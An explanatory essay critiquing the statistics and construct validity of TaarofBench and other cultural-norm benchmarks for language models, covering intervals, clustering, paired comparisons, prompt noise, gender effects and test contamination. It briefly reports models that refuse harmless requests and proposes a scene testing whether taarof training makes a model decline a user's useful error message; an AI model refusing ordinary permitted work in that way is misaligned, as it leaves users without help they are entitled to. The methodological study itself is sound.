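The meaning of the untrained model's *J* of zero depends on how it failed the direct-expected scenarios. It made the ritual move in 29 of 78 ritual-expected scenarios and failed 10 of 27 direct-expected ones, both 37%. If all 10 failures were misplaced rituals, the model performed taarof equally often whether or not the scenario called for it. If only four were, and the other six failed in some other way, the rate of misplaced ritual was 15%, and the model did distinguish the two kinds of scenario to some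 extent. A model that answered every scenario with gibberish would get a *J* of −1, although in a medical test that score would mean perfect discrimination with the labels swapped.

Researchers can remove the assumption by having the judge also record whether each reply makes the ritual move, then subtracting the rate of ritual moves in direct-expected scenarios from the rate in ritual-expected ones. If every failed reply does the opposite of what the scenario calls for, this difference equals *J*. Otherwise, it still measures how much the model's use of the ritual move depends on the scenario, and the pass rates measure how often its replies were acceptable.

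### Too little ritual, too much formality

In English, the models on TaarofBench usually erred by leaving the ritual out. Most models on BanglaSocialBench were instead too formal, overusing *apni*, the most respectful form of "you". Sijan and colleagues tested this imbalance with a binomial test, which calculates how likely such an uneven split would be if too much and too little formality were equally probable. The imbalance was significant for most of the twelve models. Errors of too much familiarity were rare in every model family.

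Sijan and colleagues suggest that models learn mostly from formal Bangla text, so *apni* becomes the safe choice. It is safe in the sense that an elder addressed as *tui* may take offence, while a niece whose aunt calls her *apni* would probably just find it strange and cold. Two models that each get 100 of the 590 questions wrong have the same accuracy, but if one errs only towards formality and the other errs equally in both directions, the second will insult many more people. Their developers would also need different remedies. Telling a model to be more deferential might help it with taarof but make it worse at talking to Bangladeshi children.

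The mix of questions also affects this result. A model can't be too formal when *apni* is the only right answer, or too familiar when *tui* is. If a set has many more *tui* questions than *apni* questions, even random guessing will produce mostly over-polite errors. Sijan and colleagues balanced the ages and settings in their scenes, so the mix is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. To rule it out, they could report how often each model was too formal or too familiar, counting only the questions where that error was possible.

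With three forms, the clearest report is a table of how often the model chose each one, broken down by the correct form. It would also include the score for answering *apni* every time, which could be far above the 42.2% that random guessing achieves.

### How much 27 scenarios can show

The direct-expected half of the fine-tuning result comes from 27 scenarios. The untrained model passed 17 of them, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 44% to 78% for its pass rate. The interval is 59% to 89% for supervised fine-tuning and 52% to 84% for preference training. These intervals overlap too much to tell which version handles direct-expected scenarios best.

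Many researchers use a simpler interval, based on the central limit theorem, that assumes the average of many results follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that on small test sets, such intervals missed the true value too often. This happened with single models and with comparisons between two models, whether the questions were independent or clustered. Wilson's method works better with small numbers, but it can't add information that the scenarios lack.

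Combining the Wilson intervals for the two kinds of scenario gives a range for *J*:

| Version of Llama 3 | *J* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.00 | −0.21 to 0.19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.37 | 0.15 to 0.52 |
| Preference training | 0.50 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

Preference training clearly improved on the untrained model, but its lead over supervised fine-tuning is uncertain. Nearly four fifths of the uncertainty in the preference-trained model's *J* comes from the 27 direct-expected scenarios, so adding more ritual-expected ones would barely reduce it. Builders who plan to report *J* should write roughly equal numbers of both kinds. An even split would also lower the scores of both constant rules to 50%.

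The training-set results are another reason for caution. Before any training, Llama 3 passed 86.6% of the direct-expected scenarios in the training set, compared with 63.0% in the test set. Its *J* was 0.26 on the training scenarios and about 0.21 on both sets together. The test set therefore probably understated the untrained model's performance and exaggerated the gain from training. After preference training, the model also did better on unseen ritual-expected scenarios (79.5%) than on the ones it had trained on (68.4%), which is the reverse of the usual pattern. The most likely explanation is that the test set happened to contain easier ritual-expected scenarios. If so, the model came close to the native speakers' 81.8% partly by luck.

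### Three variants of one scenario

These intervals understate the uncertainty because they treat every scenario as independent. GPT-4 wrote two variants of each original, so the 27 direct-expected test scenarios appear to come from only nine originals. A model that accepts the cooking instructor's cake will probably accept a similar offer in the variants. Gohari Sadr and colleagues kept each original and its variants together when they divided the set, so that no model was tested on a variant of a scene from its training. The uncertainty calculation should use the same grouping.

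Statisticians call such a family a cluster. The statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to prompts built from shared templates, estimates how much information clustering costs:

DEFF = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of scenarios in a family, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. It is 0 if one variant's result reveals nothing about the others, and 1 if all the variants always pass or fail together. Dividing the number of scenarios by DEFF gives the effective sample size. For TaarofBench, *m* is 3:

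| *ρ* | DEFF | Effective size of the 27 direct-expected scenarios | Effective size of all 105 test scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 27 | 105 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 13.5 | 52.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 35 |

If *ρ* is 0.5, the interval for preference training on direct-expected scenarios widens from 52–84% to about 44–88%. Using an effective sample size in a formula for independent items gives only an approximation, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* also notes.

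Researchers who have each scenario's result can skip the approximation and use a bootstrap. They draw families at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original set, recalculate the score, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of these scores shows how uncertain the original score is. The software library *evalci* (2026) draws whole clusters, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with groups of paraphrases of the same question. The latter also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

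According to *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, the usual corrections for clustering still understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 clusters. The fine-tuning test set has 35 clusters, and only nine of them are direct-expected.

Clustering also affects how many scenarios builders should write. To estimate a success rate of about 75% to within 10 percentage points, they need roughly 72 independent scenarios. If they write two variants of each original and *ρ* is 0.5, they need 144 scenarios in total, made up of 96 variants and 48 originals, which is 24 fewer originals than they would need without variants.

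### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same scenarios, researchers should compare them scenario by scenario. Some scenes are hard for every model, and a paired comparison removes that shared difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this for evaluations of language models, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error as

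SE = √(Var(*d*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of scenarios and *d* is the difference between the two models' results on one scenario. If only the first model passes, *d* is 1. If only the second passes, it is −1, and if they get the same result, it is 0.

The preference-trained version passed 81 of the 105 test scenarios and the supervised fine-tuned version passed 67, a difference of 13 percentage points. An unpaired calculation puts the 95% interval for that difference at about 1 to 26 points. If the preference-trained version passed 20 scenarios that the other failed, and failed six that the other passed, the paired interval would be narrower, at 4 to 23 points. But if the two versions disagreed on 62 scenarios, the most their totals allow, the interval would run from −1 to 28 points, and the difference could be due to chance. The published totals don't show which case is closer to the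 truth, so builders should release every model's result on every scenario.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested both gains over the untrained model with Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, a paired test, and found them highly significant. If the test counted variants in the same family as independent, it overstated that significance. A rough check is to assume that every family passed or failed as a unit. After preference training, the model passed 35 more scenarios, or about 12 families. If 16 families improved and four got worse, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, it passed 21 more scenarios, or seven families. If 10 improved and three got worse, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The gain from preference training is therefore secure, but the evidence for supervised fine-tuning is weaker than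 it seems.

Comparisons by topic are even less reliable. Gohari Sadr and colleagues interpret differences between topics as a sign that models have absorbed different parts of taarof. In scenarios about who sits or goes first, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 60.5% and Dorna 47.4%. Those percentages fit 23 and 18 passes out of 38 scenarios, a gap of five, and the 38 scenarios come from about 13 families. Comparing five models in pairs on 12 topics gives 120 such comparisons, and some gaps of this size will appear by chance.

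*evalci* corrects for this with Holm's procedure, among others. Researchers sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stop at the first that exceeds its threshold. Sijan and colleagues ran 60 tests to find out which features of a scene went with wrong pronouns, one for each of five features in each of twelve models. Without correction, 27 were significant. Applying Holm's procedure to their published *p*-values leaves 24. Their main conclusion about age and setting still holds, since the setting remains significant for all twelve models and the speakers' relative age for eleven. The effect of the remark's purpose, which appeared only in Llama 3.3 70B, is no longer significant. The speakers' gender was not significant for any model even before correction.

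### Noise from rewording

A model may also answer the same scenario differently if researchers ask again or reword the instructions. TaarofBench's results may include an example. In the fine-tuning experiment, Llama 3 passed 120 of 309 ritual-expected scenarios (38.8%) before fine-tuning, counting the training and test sets together. The main results give it 41.7%, or about nine more passes. The models ran at their default settings, which include some randomness, so a second run could explain the difference.

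Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured such noise on ten questions from international values surveys. They asked twelve models each question ten times in the same words, then in 30 versions that changed how the prompt described the respondent and whether its tone was neutral, friendly or combative. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

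NSR = (*σ*ₛₑₑ𝒹 + *σ*ₚᵣₒₘₚₜ) / *σ*ₘₒ𝒹ₑₗₛ

The first two terms are the standard deviations of the model's answers across repetitions and across rewordings. The third is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. Noise exceeded signal in 49 of the 117 scorable model-question pairs, and was more than twice the signal in 14.

Larger or newer models were not always steadier. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o mini's did so on only two. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the twelve models, had a ratio above 1 on one question. Yet on whether homosexuality is justifiable, Sonnet answered 25 of 29 rewordings differently from the reference wording. The median ratio for that question was still fairly low, at 0.57, because four other models consistently gave the highest answer on the scale.

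"Signal" here means the spread between models. If every model knew that the taxi passenger should pay, the spread would be close to zero, and even a little noise would produce a very large ratio. A high ratio on a norm test could therefore mean that the models are erratic or that they all know the custom. The ratio also describes asking a question only once. Averaging over many wordings reduces the noise, as long as researchers choose the wordings before they see the results. A survey answer on a ten-point scale can drift by a point or two, whereas the score for a reply to the taxi driver changes only if the reply switches between paying and not paying.

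For a scenario test, the equivalent check is to vary the instructions and keep the scene the same. TaarofBench opens each prompt with "Let's engage in a roleplay exercise". Researchers could write two more openings, collect three replies with each of the three, and average the nine results for each scenario before they calculate anything else. Results from the same scene are not independent, just as variants of a scene are not, so the bootstrap should still draw whole families. For all 450 scenarios, this would take 4,050 replies from each model. If that is too many, a random sample of families would be enough to show whether rewording moves the score by one point or by ten.

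## What a score shows about a model

Suppose a model meets 80% of the expectations in TaarofBench. Its developer could claim that it does well on these 450 scenarios, that it has mastered taarof, that it understands Iranian culture, or that Iranians will find it polite. The score can't support all of these claims equally well. Construct validity is how well a score supports a claim about what it measures. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

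Several kinds of evidence can support a claim about what a score shows. The scenarios should cover everything the claim is about (content validity). Models that score well should also do well on other tests of the same thing (convergent validity), and their scores should correlate less with scores on tests of different things (discriminant validity). The score should also predict how a model behaves when people use it (predictive validity).

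### What test builders usually report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced tests of language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned something researchers disagree about, such as harmlessness. Only 53% gave evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to, 35% compared it with similar tests, and 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Almost every article had at least one weakness. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately.

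The review recommends that builders define what they are measuring and keep other skills out of the score. They should choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of any reused data and prepare for items to leak into training data. They should also use statistics, analyse errors and explain why the test is valid. TaarofBench follows these recommendations better than most tests do, since it has a definition, a human baseline, significance tests and examples of errors. But Gohari Sadr and colleagues didn't compare its scores with those from any other test of Iranian norms.

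### Agreement with other tests

Two tests with the same name may not measure the same thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and checked which tests ranked the models alike. Knowledge tests agreed with reasoning tests about as well as reasoning tests agreed with each other. Tests of the same safety concept, such as bias, often ranked the models differently.

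BBQ, a widely used bias test, produced model rankings closer to those from the reasoning tests than to those from the other bias tests. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

Two tests can also agree because they are scored the same way. Desai and colleagues found that sharing a judge-model scoring method predicted agreement between tests better than sharing a concept did. If TaarofBench agreed closely with another test of free replies, that could be because both used a judge. A more convincing comparison would include the Iranian Social Norms set, where models choose labels, and PerCul, where they choose among written answers.

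Five models are too few to show that two tests rank models similarly, because the tests would have to rank all five in exactly the same order for the agreement to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Desai and colleagues have published scores for every model they tested, so builders of a new test could run it on some of those models and compare the rankings fairly cheaply.

Even then, the tests might agree only because large models do better at almost everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied the results of 4,395 language models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. In a standard statistical model, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. Model size accounted for about 47% of the variation in that factor, so apparent general ability may partly reflect size.

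Kearns proposed a statistical model that accounts for language model size and measurement error. In this model, three factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation in scores. A version that rescaled the scores in the same way but ignored size gave almost the same split, so the split seems to come mostly from the rescaling. When each of the 19 tasks was held out in turn, the new model predicted results better than its main rival on 12 of them, but its average advantage wasn't statistically significant. The method is promising, but it can't yet be used to establish that a test is valid.

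TaarofBench scores don't simply reflect model size, at least in English. Llama 3, with only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did better on ritual-expected scenarios than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.

Desai and colleagues also found that models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. Researchers could check whether scores on the two kinds of scenario in TaarofBench are related in the same way. If models with high ritual-expected scores usually had low direct-expected scores, the test would mostly measure how readily each model declines things.

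### Politeness is not enough

The politeness classifier Polite Guard rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies polite, but only 41.7% met the expectations of taarof, a Persian system of politeness. At least 42.8% of the replies were therefore polite by the classifier's standard but wrong by the Persian one. In one scene, a man can't reach a jar on a high shelf, and a woman remarks that shops always keep the good stuff high up. Replying as the man, Llama 3 joked along and asked her to get the saffron down. The classifier rated this polite, but under taarof the man should have hesitated before making such a direct request.

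Pass rates of 84.5% for politeness and 41.7% for taarof don't show whether the two are related, because an easy and a hard exam in the same subject also have different pass rates. About 35% of replies would pass both tests if politeness and taarof were unrelated (0.845 × 0.417), and 41.7% would if every reply that met the Persian expectation was also polite. Researchers could show which is closer to the truth by publishing how many replies passed both tests, only one or neither.

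The ordering of native, heritage and non-Iranian scores is better evidence that the test measures something besides courtesy.

### Persian prompts and the words "in Iran"

When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, scores on those where the ritual was expected rose by 33 points for GPT-4o, 32 for DeepSeek V3, 25 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 13 for Llama 3 and 11 for Dorna. English scores therefore understate what these models can do, and can also rank them in the wrong order. Llama 3 was five points ahead of DeepSeek V3 in English but about 14 behind in Persian.

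The larger models gained the most, so general ability may matter more in Persian than in English. The scores could also have risen because the models became more deferential in Persian, even in scenes that didn't call for it. To rule this out, researchers need to check that the models still accept the souvenir at the gala dinner, where deference isn't called for.

To find out how much the stock courtesies contribute, researchers could write each scene in both English and Persian, once in each language with a phrase such as *ghābel nadāre* and once with the offer in plain words. If the phrase raised scores in English too, models would be recognising the phrase itself. If plain Persian raised scores just as much, the language itself would be prompting models to follow Iranian customs.

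Gohari Sadr and colleagues also deleted the words "in Iran" from the English prompts. Llama 3's score on ritual-expected scenarios fell by 11.7 points and Dorna's by 4.5, while the three larger models' scores barely changed. They conclude that more powerful models often fail to use geographic context and that smaller ones depend on it.

Outside Iran, a passenger may be right to thank the driver and get out, so a model that has learned the custom should insist less when nothing in the scene points to Iran. A lower score without the country therefore isn't necessarily a fault. By that standard, Llama 3 responded more sensibly to the change than the larger models. The larger models' scores suggest that they replied in much the same way wherever the scene took place, and met the Persian expectation when it matched their usual replies. A clearer test would replace "Iran" with "Sweden" and have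 people in Sweden supply the new labels.

Naming the country had a much larger effect in a Portuguese test by Branco and colleagues. Their 327 factual questions never mention Portugal, because people talking to a chatbot don't usually say which country they mean. When the researchers told models to assume a Portuguese context, scores rose by 20 to 42 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 36% to 78%. A question about the year of "the republican revolution" has no single answer unless the country is specified, so the instruction supplied a missing fact. In TaarofBench, the larger models already had this information but apparently made little use of it.

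### Knowing a culture and acting on it

A model can fail to adapt to someone's culture because it doesn't recognise the culture, hasn't learned the custom or doesn't use what it has learned. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, separated these problems with a dataset called CAPRI. The dataset covers ten countries, including Iran, and tests models on units of measurement and currencies, which are easier to score than manners because each country has a standard.

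In a CAPRI conversation, the user might mention buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French retailer, and then ask what temperature a thermometer in a picture shows. The model should answer in Celsius. In a separate task, the researchers asked models which country the user came from. With one clue, the models identified about 80% of the countries, and with two they were almost always right. Their choice of units improved much more slowly as clues were added, even though they could recall each country's conventions.

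The gap shrank when the prompt told models to work out the user's background before answering. With that instruction, the best models chose units about as accurately as they identified countries, but smaller models still lagged. In a small study of translated conversations, the models didn't always use the right units even though the language made the country obvious. Human participants playing the chatbot also made mistakes. They gave suitable units in 91% of conversations about their own country, but in only 75% of the American conversations mixed in as a check.

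The models' failures on TaarofBench may have a similar cause. The prompt names Iran, so the models don't need to infer the country, and the gains in Persian suggest that the larger models know more about taarof than they show in English. Researchers could check by asking each model, in three separate conversations, to explain what the driver in the taxi scene means, to say what an Iranian passenger should do, and to play the passenger. A model that explains the custom correctly but accepts the free ride has failed to use its knowledge, while one that gets the explanation wrong probably needs to learn the custom.

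Telling a model to think about local customs before it replies might also raise its score, as it did in CAPRI. But the instruction hints that a custom is involved, so researchers would also need to give it in scenarios that call for a direct reply. Otherwise they might only be teaching the model to suspect a ritual in every scenario.

### The right reply for the wrong reason

All five models did better with female users than with male users in the 110 pairs of scenarios that differ only in gender. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 46.4% with women and 32.7% with men.

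The models' explanations help show why. In a restaurant scene, a woman offers to pay because her friend paid last time. GPT-4o insisted on paying, as taarof requires, but explained that it was customary for the man to cover the meal. In another scene, a woman offers to stay behind with the camping equipment while the others go hiking. Claude 3.5 Haiku offered to stay instead, saying it wasn't safe for a woman to be alone. Neither prompt gave the model's character a gender, but both models answered as if their character were a man.

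These replies pass, but they are poor evidence that the model knows taarof. GPT-4o passed 48 of the 110 scenes with a woman and 34 with a man, so at least 14 of its 48 successes turned into failures when only the gender changed. At least 15 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's 51 successes did the same. A stricter test would count a pair as passed only if the model met the expectation in both versions. GPT-4o could then score no more than 30.9%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku no more than 32.7%.

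One study suggests that Iranians may use more taarof with women, so Gohari Sadr and colleagues ask whether the models are distorting Iranian expectations or reflecting a real difference. Researchers could test this by giving native speakers the same pairs, showing each person only one version of each scene. Even if Iranians did treat men and women differently, a reply about women's safety would still misrepresent a courtesy labeled as applying to everyone.

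### Command of the norm or a habit of refusing

Llama 3's score on the direct-expected scenarios rose slightly after preference training, which suggests that the model learned more than a habit of refusing. But there were only 27 of these scenarios, so the test could easily have missed a moderate habit of refusing.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues publish six failures from the two trained versions, which give mixed evidence about what the model learned. In all six, the model performed too little taarof. In one, answering as a child, it asked at once for an elderly neighbour's strawberries, which a model that refused everything wouldn't have done. But three of the scenes call for keeping an opinion or preference to oneself rather than declining an offer. For example, when an elderly relative asks where the family should go for New Year's, a young guest should let others speak first, but the model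 suggested a firework display. It may have learned to decline offers better than it learned the deference behind declining. All six examples come from ritual-expected scenarios, so they couldn't have shown the model refusing when it shouldn't.

The published split is also a fairly easy test of learning. It keeps variants of one scene together, but the same kinds of taarof can appear in both training and testing. A harder test would leave whole kinds out of training. For example, researchers could train a model only on scenes where it should decline something, then test it on scenes where taarof requires it to offer something. The scenes below would also help to show whether a model has learned the norm or only a habit. Iranian raters would have to confirm the expected responses, and Swedish raters would have to confirm the one for Stockholm.

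| Scene | A habit of refusing | Command of taarof |
|---|---|---|
| A host offers chocolate again after two refusals | Refuses again | Accepts |
| A taxi driver in Stockholm waives the fare | Insists on paying | Thanks the driver |
| A friend admires the scarf that the model's character is wearing | Plays down the compliment | Also offers the friend the scarf |
| Two people reach a queue at the same moment | Goes ahead, as there is nothing to refuse | Invites the other person to go first |
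| A user who needs help with a program offers to send the full error message | Says it couldn't trouble the user | Asks for the message |

The last scene, which is not a role-play, checks whether training on taarof has also changed how the model behaves in ordinary work, where politely declining useful information would be unhelpful.

Each scene in which accepting is right should be paired with one in which refusing is right, and the model should get credit only if it passes both. A model that always refuses would score zero, and one that chose by coin toss would pass 25% of the pairs on average.

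*CCBENCH* (2026) tests cultural competence in answers to health questions. Some of its imaginary users follow a custom of their culture and others avoid it. The score is the harmonic mean of a model's success with the two groups, so a model that stereotyped users by assuming they all followed the custom would score zero. The same model would be rewarded on a test made up only of users who followed it.

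### Behaviour in use

A model could play a taxi passenger well in a role-play and still give a visitor bad advice, or it could perform taarof clumsily despite explaining it clearly. Few people will ask a chatbot to play a taxi passenger. They are more likely to ask it to draft a reply to an Iranian host, translate an invitation or explain whether a colleague really meant to share lunch.

*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), a review of research on culture and language models, treats resemblance to real use as part of what a test measures. Models' self-reports may poorly predict their behavior in use. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' questionnaire answers with ratings of 2,500 replies to practical prompts. People rated 300 of those replies because judge models may share biases with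 the models they rate.

A similar study of taarof could collect real requests from Iranians and from foreigners who deal with them. Several models would answer each request, and native speakers would rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If models with high TaarofBench scores also gave better help, the role-play could be a useful substitute for such a study. No one has yet published this kind of evidence for TaarofBench.

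Developers may not want their models to meet every expectation in the set. In one scene, a boss proposes a sushi dinner, and an employee with a seafood allergy is expected not to mention it at first. This may accurately describe good manners in an Iranian office, but an assistant that advised a user to hide an allergy could cause harm.

### Is one ritual enough?

Gohari Sadr and colleagues chose a narrow focus, which Branco and colleagues object to, in order to establish a reliable method on one practice before extending it to others. They also propose studying whether a model that learns one cultural norm gets better or worse at others.

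A narrow test makes a model's failures easier to diagnose. When a model fails to insist on paying a bill, a developer knows what went wrong, whereas a score of 60% on a test that mixes food, history, religion and manners doesn't show what the model lacks. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a broad ability separately. Broad tests can also cover less than they appear to. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) examined 20 cultural tests and found six common design choices that reduce culture to surface traits or stereotypes. A survey of 105 cultural tests, cited in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, found that they concentrate on majority populations and national categories and cover minorities much less.

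But a test that covers a custom in depth can still be about a cliché. Taarof is one of the first customs visitors to Iran read about in guidebooks, so a model's training data may contain far more about it than about how Iranians behave at a funeral or in a shared flat. A high score on taarof could therefore overstate the model's familiarity with Iran.

The disagreement is about whether skill at taarof predicts skill at other Iranian norms, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Even within taarof, the models did best on gifts and worst on requests and compliments. Gohari Sadr and colleagues suggest that gifts are easier because people in China, Japan and Arab countries also refuse them at first, so the custom appears more often in training data. Models also predicted the cultural differences in the Global Study of Everyday Norms much better for kissing than for talking. If results vary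 this much between behaviours, a taarof score is unlikely to represent a model's skill at Iranian norms in general.

Researchers could test this directly by giving the Iranian Social Norms items to Llama 3 before and after its taarof training. A clear improvement would suggest that the model had learned something broader about Iran. If only its taarof score rose, developers should claim no more than that it is better at taarof. They should describe the existing scores even more narrowly, because those scores come from single written replies and leave out tone of voice, gesture and later turns.

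### When the answers become public

Gohari Sadr and colleagues published the full dataset on GitHub and Hugging Face. The five models in their study came out before the test did, so they could not have learned from it. Developers may have trained any later model on the scenarios and expected responses, perhaps without knowing it. A high score could then reflect memory of the items.

The fine-tuning experiment gives a rough idea of how much exposure to test items could inflate a score. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3 did far better on the ritual-expected scenarios it had trained on than on new ones. Preference training produced no such gap, so exposure doesn't always have this effect. A single exposure to the items among billions of other pages would probably have a weaker effect than targeted training.

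Builders can look for leaks by checking whether a model can fill in missing text from the test files. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which researchers hid answer options from well-known tests, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Models correctly guessed the missing option more than half the time, which would be very difficult without having seen the questions. TaarofBench's scene about borrowing a guitar mentions a zero-carb diet, which could serve as an accidental marker. If a model given the opening of that scene continued it by mentioning the diet, it would almost certainly have seen the item. Builders can also create a marker on purpose by adding a random string of characters to every file, then checking whether new models can complete it.

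Keeping some items private is safer. Branco and colleagues keep their Portuguese questions offline and share them only with people who give a good reason. But outsiders can't easily find mistakes in private items. Readers could spot the Iranian professor's Thanksgiving dinner only because Gohari Sadr and colleagues published the item. Private items can also leak when researchers test a commercial model, because they have to send the items to the company that runs it.

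A reasonable compromise is to publish about half of the scenarios and keep the rest for testing. The builders should keep all scenarios adapted from the same original scene in the same half, because a model trained on the restaurant bill scenario has an advantage on the popcorn version. They can compare each new model's scores on the two halves. If a model does much better on the public half, and older models found both halves equally hard, it was probably trained on the published answers.
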